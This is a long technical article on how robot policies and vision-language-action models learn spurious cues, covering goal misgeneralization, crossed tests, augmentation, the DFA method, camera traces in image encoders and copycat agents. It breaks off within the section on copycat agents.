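# Spurious Cues That People Cannot Perceive or Name: How Far Human-Specified Invariances Protect Learned Policies

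## How a policy learns the wrong cue, and what augmentation is meant to do

In robot learning, a policy is a function that turns observations into actions. A visuomotor policy takes camera images as input. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that is built on a pretrained image-and-text model and takes a written instruction along with the images. Engineers fit policies to recorded or simulated experience, which nearly always contains features that accompany the right action but have no bearing on it, such as the colour of the wall behind the table or the angle of the camera. A policy can learn to act on one of these features, and it will work well as long as the feature still accompanies the right action.

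The usual remedy is for a person to decide what should not matter and vary it in the training data, so that it stops predicting the action. This requires knowing what to vary, but people may neither notice nor have words for some cues, such as pixel statistics, traces that a particular camera leaves, or regularities of timing.

The intended feature is the part of the observation that should decide the action, such as the position of the cup that the instruction asks for. A spurious cue is a part that predicts the right action in training but is irrelevant to the task. A spurious cue is named once a person has identified and described it, and unnamed until then.

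### Why training leaves the choice open

Behavioural cloning is a common way to train a policy from demonstrations. A person performs the task, the system records pairs of observations and actions, and training adjusts the policy until it predicts each action from the paired observation. Training rewards accurate predictions regardless of which features of the observation they depend on.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives properly on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, because the light, though an effect of braking, coincides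 with it almost perfectly in the recordings.

That case is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran the experiment in Atari games, printing a small number on the screen to show the player's previous action. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted unseen expert moves better than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played. They point to the same pattern in earlier driving results, where a policy with access to the car's past positions fitted the held-out recordings better but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The standard check, testing on recordings kept back from training, can therefore favour the worse policy, because those recordings contain the same coincidences as the training recordings.

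The other main way to train a policy is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and receives a reward. The reward depends on the outcome rather than on imitation, but it can still fail to distinguish between cues. If the goal in every training maze is a red cross, the policy gets the same reward whether it learns to seek red things or crosses. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents on objects of this kind through more than 100 different training sequences, then offered them pairs of unfamiliar objects. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, and shape usually influenced them more than colour. In a similar maze, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and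 a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In neither study had the training reward favoured one cue over the other.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, divide the factors behind an observation into those that bear on the task (u) and all the others (v). The right action depends on u alone. But if v also determines the right action throughout the training data, a policy that uses v can reproduce every training action as well as one that uses u, and more data of the same kind won't change that. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a training procedure underspecified, because many different predictors do equally well on held-out data and the procedure returns an arbitrary one of them. They found that changing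 only the random seed could produce predictors that rely on different shortcuts.

"Arbitrary" here still allows some candidates to be more likely than others. According to *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), a shortcut arises when v is easier for the model to learn than u, which can happen even when u is the better predictor. Ease depends on the learner, so a feature that is faint or meaningless to a person may be easy for a network to learn. Nothing in the formal account requires v to be visible to people.

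### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else nothing, so the reward was exactly what the designers wanted. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

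This is called goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, the policy competently pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though training rewarded the right behaviour. This differs from a plain loss of competence, where the agent gets stuck or dies. Langosco and colleagues formalise the distinction by comparing how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal and if it is following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, they calculated that a policy that walked reliably to the goal's former location was almost certainly goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and moved at random elsewhere had about a 7% probability of being goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers look at what the policy does in place of the intended task.

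Watching an agent does not always show what it has learned. One that runs to the end of the level could have learned to "go right" or to "go to the wall", and the training levels do not separate the two. Langosco and colleagues had built the correlation themselves, but they still needed a further experiment to say what the agent had learned from it, so they built a wall that it could pass through. The agent kept going right all 114 times that it reached the wall, yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall.

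Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but that had not helped because the coin was always in the same place. But random variation is not always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that domain randomization, which trains on randomly varied environments and maximises average reward, still produced goal misgeneralization in grid worlds. Average reward can stay high even when the policy fails in the few environments where the two goals require different behaviour. Methods that concentrate training on environments where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward did better.

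### Making the task and the cue disagree

Finding out which feature a policy uses requires testing it in situations where the candidate features call for different actions. A crossed test does this by pairing each task with the cue that accompanied a different task in training.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) give a clean example in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. A simulated two-armed robot must put a cube on the left or right mat, as instructed. In all 400 training episodes, the background is brown when the instruction is "left" and white when it is "right". The crossed test pairs "left" with white and "right" with brown. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed trials in which the policy follows the background instead of the instruction. The experimenters judge this by which arm reaches for the cube.

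| Policy | Success on trained pairings | Success when crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |

All four VLAs learned from the same episodes and perform indistinguishably on the trained pairings. Their success rates on the crossed test are similarly low, but the last column shows that they fail in different ways. π0 competently carries out the wrong task every time. SmolVLA almost never finishes the right task, but it doesn't switch to the wrong one either; it fails because it can't act competently in the unfamiliar combination. A designer who attributed SmolVLA's failure to reliance on the background would try to fix the wrong problem.

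Results with swapped camera views are similar but less extreme. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline policy that never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73, where 1 means always doing the other task. On a physical arm, Xing and colleagues measured a shortcut score of 0.6 for π0, with a 20% success rate.

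A crossed test has an obvious limit. Gerigk and colleagues could cross the backgrounds because they had chosen them.

### What augmentation enforces

The property that everybody wants here is invariance. A policy π is invariant to a change T if

π(x) = π(T(x))

for every observation x. If T repaints the background, an invariant policy takes the same action before and after the repainting. Where the policy outputs probabilities, the two sides are probability distributions over actions, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the definition in that form.

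Targeted augmentation tries to produce this property by adding copies of the training data in which only a named cue differs and the action stays the same. If every "left" and "right" episode is copied with the other background, each task appears equally often against brown and against white. The background then no longer predicts the action, and a policy that relies on it will make errors. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) instead penalises the policy directly for any difference between its outputs on x and on T(x). Both methods work only for changes that somebody has supplied, and even then only approximately, because training covers a finite number of examples.

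Ideally, the policy's action would not depend on any irrelevant feature of the observation. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* writes this as P(a | u, v) = P(a | u), where u is the task-relevant features and v is all the irrelevant ones. Augmentation provides only π(x) = π(T(x)) for one transformation T, or for a list of them. Suppose that the brown-background episodes also came from a different camera, which left a faint trace in the pixels of the robot's arm. Repainting the background doesn't change the arm, so the policy could satisfy π(x) = π(T(x)) perfectly for every background and still use the trace to choose left or right, ignoring the instruction.

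Choosing T also takes some knowledge of the task. Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but in a game where the agent moves left or right, as Raileanu and colleagues point out, mirroring the image reverses which action earns the reward, so keeping the old action would teach the policy the wrong move. They automated the choice of transformation, with good results on unseen game levels, but their most successful method chose from eight transformations that people had already specified, such as cropping, greyscale and rotation. When the system learned its own transformation instead, average performance on unseen levels was about the same as with no augmentation.

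Current robotics practice follows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) generates new surroundings and table surfaces for recorded demonstrations, consistently across several cameras. Replacing half of the real data with these altered copies raised the success rate among unfamiliar distracting objects from 18.0% to 45.3% across three physical tasks, though with only one policy trained per task and recipe. The method deliberately preserves the actions, the timing, and the pixels of the robot and task objects because the policy needs them to learn the task, so any spurious cue in them also remains.

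Broad changes can still remove cues that people don't know about. Replacing the entire background removes every cue in it, and the person only has to name the region, not its contents. Tandon and colleagues also tried crude noise and similar corruptions outside the protected pixels, and with distracting objects this did about as well as an established generative method (52.0% against 53.3%). But broad changes must leave the relevant parts of the observation intact, and those parts can also contain spurious cues.

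### How a cue escapes people

Some cues are too faint for people to see. Compression, resizing and the camera itself change pixel values by amounts that the eye cannot detect but that a network can use, because it takes those values as input. Looking more closely will not reveal these cues, but a suitable instrument may.

Other cues, such as the brake light, are in plain view, but nobody attends to them. If asked, anyone would agree at once that the car should not brake because the light is on. People lack only a reason to look for these cues, so a checklist or a well-chosen comparison might be enough to reveal them.

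The hardest cues to deal with are those that can be measured but match no concept a person would offer. A combination of values across thousands of pixels may predict the action but have no name. Regularities in timing can be similar. A policy that receives several recent frames can infer the action just taken and repeat it, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories (2020)* calls the copycat problem. That cue has a name now because researchers studied it, but someone asked to list what is in the video would probably not have mentioned it. Even with a measurement of such a cue, a person may be unable to say what to vary.

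Human-in-the-loop methods, in which a user identifies the irrelevant concept and augmentation trains the policy to ignore it, run into all three. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method. It starts from the observation that people are not good at working out which feature made a policy fail, and it assumes a known set of visual concepts that covers only some of what affects behaviour.

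A defence built from human descriptions may not cover every cue a learner can use. This concern arises even with ordinary robot data, where nobody planted a cue. Xing and colleagues took three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many sources, and told them to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. The researchers could show that the policies were relying on irrelevant features of the scene, but could not identify which ones.

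## Applying a fix that a person specifies

The clearest worked procedure for a fix of this kind is Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), which Peng and colleagues designed for robots that have already left the factory. In their running example, a robot trained to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes into the coffee table when a buyer tells it "get my mug" and the mug is glass. The designers could have trained it to ignore what a mug is made of, but they had no way of knowing that they should. Whether the material matters depends on the person giving the instruction, and another buyer might regard the glass object as a cup and want the robot to leave it alone when asked for a mug.

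Finding out that the material caused the crash is a separate job, which DFA hands to a search.

### From a failed run to a fine-tuned policy

1. The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it failed.
2. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. The system edits the starting scene and runs the unchanged policy in each edited version, until it has the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the user's.
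4. The user sees the failed run and the successful one, along with the property that differs (ceramic instead of glass), and says whether that property should affect the task.
5. If it should not, the system copies the demonstration once for every value of the property, keeping the user's actions.
6. The system fine-tunes the policy on the demonstration and its copies. If the robot still fails, the cycle starts again.

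Step 3 is an optimisation problem. The system represents a scene as a list of objects, each with properties such as colour and shape. Let Δ be an edit to that list and n(Δ) the number of properties it changes. Let hₜ be the user's action at time step t, and aₜ(Δ) the policy's action at the same step when it starts from the edited scene. The search solves

minimise n(Δ), subject to |aₜ(Δ) − hₜ| < ε for every time step t.

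The method picks the edit that changes the fewest properties while bringing every one of the policy's actions within a tolerance ε of the user's. It only runs the policy, so it needs no access to the training data or the network's internals. Peng and colleagues call the successful run a counterfactual demonstration, because it shows how the robot behaves in a scene that differs from the real one in a known way.

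Steps 5 and 6 are ordinary targeted augmentation. DFA adds a way to choose the transformation after a failure, with the user's consent.

### How well people did

Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated domains. In the simplest, an agent crosses an empty square to a coloured goal. In Minigrid, it fetches a key, unlocks a door and then walks to the goal. In VIMA, a robot arm puts one object on another, and the objects come in 29 shapes and 81 colours. After training, they changed a property of an object, added a distracting object, or moved something. They wrote the tasks so that the same change could matter in one task but not in another. For example, a new goal colour matters for "go to the yellow goal" but not for "go to any goal".

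In a pilot, five people tried without help to pick out the properties that mattered in VIMA tasks, and none of them beat chance. Two included too many properties. When told that the task was to put the flower on the pan, they added the colours of both objects because they could not tell how colour would affect the robot. The other three included too few. A property that never varies is easy to overlook, even when it is visible and on the list. When the task named a blue pan, these three included its colour but not its shape, because the object in front of them was a pan and they did not picture it as anything else.

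The main study had 20 participants, only two of whom had worked with machine learning. Each did 12 tasks, for a total of 240 responses. A response was correct only if it identified both the right object and the right property. In all three domains, people who saw the counterfactual demonstration were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the failure (p < .001). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the longest list of properties.

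The p-value makes this result look a little firmer than it is. Peng and colleagues call the design between-subjects, but the procedure they describe presents each task first without the counterfactual and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the task twice. The chi-squared test also treats responses as independent, although each person gave a dozen. A larger reservation is that someone who sees two scenes that differ only in the colour of the goal mostly has to spot the difference. The study therefore shows that people can identify a cause from a good counterfactual, but not how well they would do with a bad one. The demonstrations behind the counterfactuals also came from a program, whereas in a home they would come from the user.

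Users' responses to the suggested edits differed significantly between tasks where the edited property mattered and matching tasks where it was irrelevant (p < .001). When the property mattered (the instruction asked for the blue object, and the counterfactual showed the robot succeeding with a red one), users correctly rejected the edit 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, they would have approved training that teaches the robot to ignore a distinction they needed.

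The last experiment tested whether more accurate answers from users lead to better policies. It compared four ways of choosing which property to augment: at random, with the accuracy of users who saw only the failure, with the accuracy of users who saw counterfactuals, and with an oracle that always chose the correct property. In the two human conditions, which were simulated, the system augmented the correct property as often as that group of users had identified it and a random one otherwise. Fine-tuning became more efficient as the feedback became more accurate. Every task in this comparison involved an irrelevant property or distractor that was on the list.

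### A list and an editor

Peng and colleagues state two assumptions behind DFA. The first is that the designers have a partial list of concepts, such as colour and shape. They must know in advance which properties may vary, but not which values those properties will take.

The second assumption is that an editor can change any concept on the list, add or remove an object, and turn the result back into an image that the policy can take as input. This is easy in a simulator, because the program that drew a red mug can draw a blue one. Editing a photograph of a real kitchen requires a generative image model. Peng and colleagues were optimistic about these models in 2023. *Guardian* (2025), which builds examples of robot failures for training failure detectors, still avoided image editing, on the grounds that current models were too physically unreliable for synthesising altered robot runs.

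An unreliable editor is a particular problem when the cue the policy actually uses is faint. A generative model that turns glass into ceramic produces new pixels, and this may erase a camera trace or a compression pattern in the old ones. If the policy had been using either one, the edit could fix the failure for a reason unrelated to glass.

DFA's exhaustive search may also be impractical, particularly in cluttered scenes, according to its paper. A VIMA scene with two objects, each of which can take any of 29 shapes and 81 colours, allows 216 edits that change one property and more than 16,000 that change two. A longer list covers more causes, but it also means more edits to search and more chances of a wrong answer.

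### When the cause is not on the list

Suppose the robot hit the coffee table because the buyer's camera leaves a trace that the factory's cameras did not, and not because of the glass. Nothing on the list describes the trace. The search can then end in two ways.

The search for a counterfactual may find nothing. Peng and colleagues included a mild version of this case. In their navigation task, the goal was always in the bottom right corner during training, much like the coin in CoinRun, and they then moved it to the bottom left. Anybody could have named position as the cause, but the editable properties did not include it, so there was no valid counterfactual and the correct answer for the user was "none".

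An empty search is frustrating for the user, who has watched the robot fail and shown it what to do, but at least the system doesn't make up an explanation. It then fine-tunes the policy on that one demonstration, without any copies. The robot may now manage that scene but fail again in the next room, and the user then has to give another demonstration. This makes DFA ordinary imitation learning, with the user supplying examples one by one, which is the work it was supposed to avoid.

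The search can also find no explanation when the cause is on the list. For example, the user may have gone round the table on the left, while the policy, in an edited scene, would have gone round on the right. Both routes reach the mug, but the actions differ by more than ε. A user who hears that there is no explanation cannot know whether the policy relied on a hidden cue or the routes simply differed.

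The other possibility is that a listed edit restores the right behaviour even though the listed property did not cause the failure. The optimisation problem allows this because it requires only that the policy act correctly after the edit. Ceramic mugs may have appeared with the right movements so reliably in training that a ceramic mug affects the policy more than the camera trace does. Or the policy may be so close to switching actions that almost any change to its input makes it switch.

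*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes such a balanced policy, for a robot that has to put a mustard bottle in the left bin. After its grip on the cap slips, the robot carries the bottle to the right in 14 of 32 attempts and to the left in 13. A search that recoloured the bottle would have a roughly even chance of seeing it go left and wrongly identifying colour as the cause. The paper also describes a failure that doesn't correspond to any object property, in which the policy treated "left" as a diagonal direction and so put a cube behind a bowl.

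Testing more edits makes an accidental match more likely. If each of the 216 single edits in the VIMA example had an independent 1% chance of producing the right actions by luck, at least one would do so with probability 1 − 0.99²¹⁶, or about 89%. This figure is only an illustration, because real edits are not independent and a long sequence of precise movements is harder to match by luck than a single choice between two bins. Lowering ε would remove some lucky matches, but more searches would fail to find any edit.

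The user cannot tell a lucky match from a correct diagnosis. The robot fails with the glass mug and succeeds with the ceramic one. The system prompts the user to say whether the material should matter, and the user truthfully says no. DFA also prompts the user to confirm the diagnosis, but the user's only evidence is the pair of runs that the search produced. The system then makes copies of the demonstration in every material, and the camera trace survives in all of them, just as it would survive a repainted background. The fine-tuning data came from the same kitchen, so the robot will probably succeed when it tries again there, which satisfies the user and ends the cycle.

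Peng and colleagues did not design any of their test tasks to produce such a match, so their results can't show how often users would recognize one as misleading, though it is hard to see what would alert them.

### The case for using it anyway

DFA is still worth using for the failures it was designed for. The user gives one demonstration and answers a question about mugs, without needing to know anything about neural networks. The alternative is to collect demonstrations with many different mugs, or to augment everything and risk training the policy to ignore a difference that this user cares about. Factory testing would not reveal whether a given household counts a glass as a mug.

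Automation can reduce the labour further. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), an AI agent takes a failure observed in simulation and shifts the robot and objects to create more scenes with the same kind of failure. The policy then trains on equal parts corrective examples from those scenes and original demonstrations.

Many failures have causes that people can name. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a real robot that picks up requested objects. It succeeded 91.7% of the time under familiar conditions, 83.3% under new lighting and 80.6% among new distracting objects. Success fell to 52.8% with patterned paper on the table and to 45.8% with a new camera angle. Combining the new table surface with new distractors lowered success only slightly further than the new surface alone, to 50.0%, which is encouraging for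 a method that looks for one change at a time. But the camera angle, the most damaging of these changes, is not a property of any object, so a list confined to objects would omit it. Xie and colleagues chose their factors beforehand, so their figures show how much nameable changes can hurt performance, but not what share of failures those changes cause.

D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *It's Not Just More Demos*, without using a failed run or a user. They measured how much a policy's actions shifted under changes that should not matter, such as lighting, table surfaces, distractors and a cloth under the object. Changes that shifted the actions more also tended to cause more failures, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.88 in two simulated tasks. They then fine-tuned the policies on a few examples chosen to cover different kinds of wrong response.

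| Average success under the listed changes | Before repair | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube between arms (20 examples) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Stacking cubes (30 examples) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Without the changes, the original policies had succeeded in 96% and 90% of runs, so a small, well-aimed repair recovered most of the first policy's lost performance and much of the second's. However, repairs aimed at a single kind of change, which is what one round of DFA provides, always left at least one test condition with no successes. On colours, shadows and distractors not used in the repair, the benefit was only partial, and large random sets did best. D'urso and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot later meets a change that provokes a response unlike any in the candidate set, their method can neither find nor repair it.

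### What the authors changed afterwards

Between 2024 and 2025, Peng and several DFA co-authors changed what the person specifies and what the system infers. In one line of work, the person says what matters and the system treats everything else as irrelevant. For *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and why. If someone mentions only colour, the system swaps the mushrooms' other features, such as weight and smell, and assumes that the preference stays the same. In a study with 36 people, the same number of comparisons produced more accurate models of their preferences with this method, without significantly increasing their frustration. The method can go wrong when people leave out a feature that matters. Three of the five people in the DFA pilot did so, and this method would have swapped the features they left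 out. As a precaution, it swaps only values that occur in the pair being compared.

Applied to images, the reversal can remove cues that nobody knows about. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a description of the task and had it choose the relevant objects from a list. The policy then received a mask with ones for those objects' pixels and zeros everywhere else. This silhouette contains no texture, so the policy cannot use a faint trace in the pixels of a mug, whether or not anybody knows about it. In a study with 18 people, the approach took far less of their time than choosing the features by hand, and the resulting policies did better than ordinary imitation when textures changed or distractors appeared.

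That is more protection against unnamed cues than DFA offers, although the experiments did not test for such cues. But a silhouette also discards details that some tasks need, and a person or program has to draw it correctly. The simulator supplied perfect outlines, but on a real Spot robot most failures came from a captioning model that could not describe an object it had detected.

Discarding information is also risky when the language model chooses badly. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025), which shares the co-author Andreea Bobu with DFA, uses a gentler method to learn a reward function, a score for how well a movement suits the user. The language model marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training adds noise to each of the others and penalises any change in the score, so failing to mark a relevant number discourages its use without deleting it.

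They also measured how often the marks were wrong. Given clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Given vague instructions such as "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of those it marked were irrelevant. Even so, when movements on a real arm were chosen with these scores, their shortfall from the best available was 44.8% smaller than with a method that lacked the marks. The 19 numbers are all positions and rotations, so pixel cues could not arise.

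The other line of work deals with preferences the user has not stated. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for pairs of demonstrations whose differences the instruction does not explain. For instance, a person may steer the robot around a drill on the floor but straight across a shirt. A language model suggests reasons for the difference, such as a wish to avoid electronics. If no suggestion stands out, the system asks the user. The robot then avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in training. The 12 people who tried the system found that it took much less effort than correcting a list of features. In simulation, it tended to do better than the earlier methods, significantly so in four of nine tasks.

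Only one of these projects lets the list of features grow. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a single feature, the distance to the goal. If the best movement under the current features does not resemble the human demonstration, a language model compares the two, proposes a missing feature and writes the code to compute it. On a task where a robot arm had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the method obtained 0.90 of the achievable reward when the goal moved, compared with 0.53 when the language model proposed all its features at once without seeing the demonstration. On a task that required keeping away from a person, it did no better than having the language model write the whole reward (0.66 against 0.67).

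Letting the list grow does not answer the objection that DFA's list is incomplete, because the added features are things the human demonstrator cared about, whereas a spurious cue is something only the policy responds to. The method stops adding features once it has explained the person's behaviour, and in the experiments it used the true list of features to determine when to stop. A stated limitation is that the method works only where the language model's priors match the desired behaviour. For the arm and the simpler navigation tasks, the prompts also instruct the model to base its answer on objects visible in the scene, which rules out a camera trace from the start.

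## Cues that people miss in images and in timing

The camera trace in the mug example was invented, but real ones exist, and some of the image-processing networks that robots use record them.

### What an image encoder records about the camera

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that the rest of a system uses. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learned by matching pictures to text. Robot policies use the same encoders. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, for example, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) built the policies for their simulated two-armed robot on SigLIP.

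Ramos and colleagues first processed each photograph with a randomly chosen setting, such as one of six levels of JPEG compression or one of three degrees of sharpening. They then trained a linear classifier, which does little more than add up weighted numbers, to identify the setting from an encoder's embedding of the photograph. The encoder stayed fixed, so any information the classifier used was already in the embedding. With encoders that had learned from text, accuracy could exceed 80% for compression, sharpening and resizing. Guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two.

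Cameras are harder to study, because nobody can retake an old photograph with another camera. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their recorded camera settings. A picture's subject can hint at the camera (people who photograph birds favour long lenses), so they blanked out the central 95% of each image, leaving a thin border with almost nothing recognisable in it. No photographer appeared in both the training and the test set. The remaining signal was weak, but with every text-trained encoder, the classifier still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and with some encoders more than 30%. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

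Recognition may not depend on a trace even if a classifier can detect it, so Ramos and colleagues tested for dependence. They classified each test picture by the categories of the reference pictures with the nearest embeddings. Accuracy barely fell when all the reference pictures had one compression setting and the test picture had another. For the text-trained encoders, it fell considerably when reference pictures from the wrong categories shared the test picture's compression setting and those from the right category did not. Of the traces tested, compression reduced accuracy the most. Encoders trained without labels or text, on heavily distorted images, were least affected.

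This arrangement is effectively a crossed test. A conventional robustness check, which changes the compression of every image at once, would have suggested that compression barely affects these encoders. The compression trace does harm when it correlates with the answer, as it could in a robot dataset where each laboratory contributed its own task and used its own camera.

To test the effect of the camera itself, the team built PairCams, a collection of 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among other pictures. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder that was nearly perfect when they came from the other type could fall below 85%. In more than one search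 in seven, it picked a different object photographed with the query's type of camera over the correct match.

Ramos and colleagues describe these traces as often imperceptible, but they did not test whether people could see them. Few people would notice the difference between two high-quality JPEG settings. Most would notice strong sharpening, or the difference between a 2004 compact camera and a recent phone, if they saw the images side by side, but they would dismiss it as picture quality. The traces therefore include some that people cannot see and others that they do not attend to. People already have concepts for them, since "compression" and "camera model" are ordinary words. The experiments covered only recognition and retrieval, and no robot acted on the traces.

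### Red plus green

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent on a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. The explanation was stranger than the clear preference for colour over shape that the agent had seemed to show.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. The game draws its picture at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem 20% of the time. In many of the trials, the agent may have had only one object to go to. They rebuilt the maze at a fixed small size, with objects in pure colours that stayed visible. This also cut a training run from 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, which let them do so many runs.

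They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. When the agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most went for the gem. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents went for the line, while others still chose the gem, and both groups navigated competently. An observer would conclude from the red-line test that the agents had learned to follow colour, but from the green-line test that many of them had learned to follow shape.

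A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. In the green channel, a green line on a black background looks exactly like the yellow line from training, and a red line does not appear at all. An agent could learn to find its goal through either the red or the green channel, and which one it learns is arbitrary. If it relies on the green channel, it can detect only the gem in the first test, but in the second it detects both the gem and the green line and can go for the line, which looks familiar. If it relies on the red channel, it can detect the red line but not the green one, so in the second test it can detect only the gem.

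The evidence partly supports this account. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the coloured backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between green and red lines. An agent's preference there explained a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56). Another result, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain, went against the account. Agents trained on a red line against black had only one channel to learn from, so they should have had no such choice to make, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

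They also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The researchers searched for outliers across 11 tests, so it is unsurprising that some agent was extreme in one of them. But each test covered 1,000 mazes, so random measurement error is an unlikely explanation. Carefully studying one of the other 511 agents would not have revealed Agent-439's preference, even though the same procedure produced them all.

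People have the concept here, since any programmer knows how a screen makes yellow, but they lack the experience. Human vision gives no conscious access to separate color channels, so nobody looks at the maze and sees an object that is bright in the green channel. The cue is still visible, since the line that carries it is the most conspicuous thing on the screen, but people fail to attend to it because they perceive it as something else.

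A person could still remove the agent's dependence on a single colour channel without knowing about it, by deciding that colour should not matter and recolouring the goal during training. But someone who first tested the agent only with a green line could conclude that it had learned the shape and see nothing to fix.

### Race in X-rays

Earlier work found that networks use patterns people do not perceive. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) made tiny changes to photographs so that a network mistook each one for another category, then labelled each photograph with that wrong category. The labels looked false to people, but a new network trained on these pictures still recognised unaltered photographs far better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that carry real information about the categories.

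The best-known example of a cue that people have been unable to name comes from medicine. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists do not know how to do. On X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone gave only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the team filtered out fine or coarse detail, and even from images so degraded that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

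Two years later, Lotter (2024) gave part of the answer in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, finding that technical settings for taking and processing the images influenced the networks' predictions, partly because of biases in the clinical datasets. Correcting for differences in these settings, without using any patient's race, also reduced a known tendency to underdiagnose some groups.

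People can therefore name at least part of this cue after all, because it turned out to involve settings that hospital staff already had words for. Those words describe the source of the pattern, and nobody can point to the pixels involved. Knowing the source may be enough for augmentation, because an engineer can then vary it or balance it across the data. The rest of the cue still has no agreed explanation, much as the colour channel left almost half of the variation between maze agents unexplained.

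On this evidence, "not yet named" is a fairer description of these cues than "unnameable", and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could show a cue can never be named. But someone who has to list the irrelevant features before training starts still can't include a cue that nobody has named yet. In both cases, researchers named the cue because they were trying to explain a surprising result, and a policy that passes its tests gives nobody a reason to look. In the X-ray study, Gichoya and colleagues also trained their networks to predict race, which shows that the images contain that information but not that a network trained to diagnose disease relies on it.

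### Copying the last action

A single camera frame does not show how fast a car is moving, so designers often give a policy several recent frames. These extra frames make the copycat problem possible.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* illustrates the problem using the example of a car at a traffic light. The expert brakes while the light is red and accelerates when it turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only when the light changes. In a recording, that mistake lasts a single frame, because the next frames show the expert's car already moving and the policy copies that. When the policy drives the car itself, the previous action it repeats is its own braking, so the car never moves.

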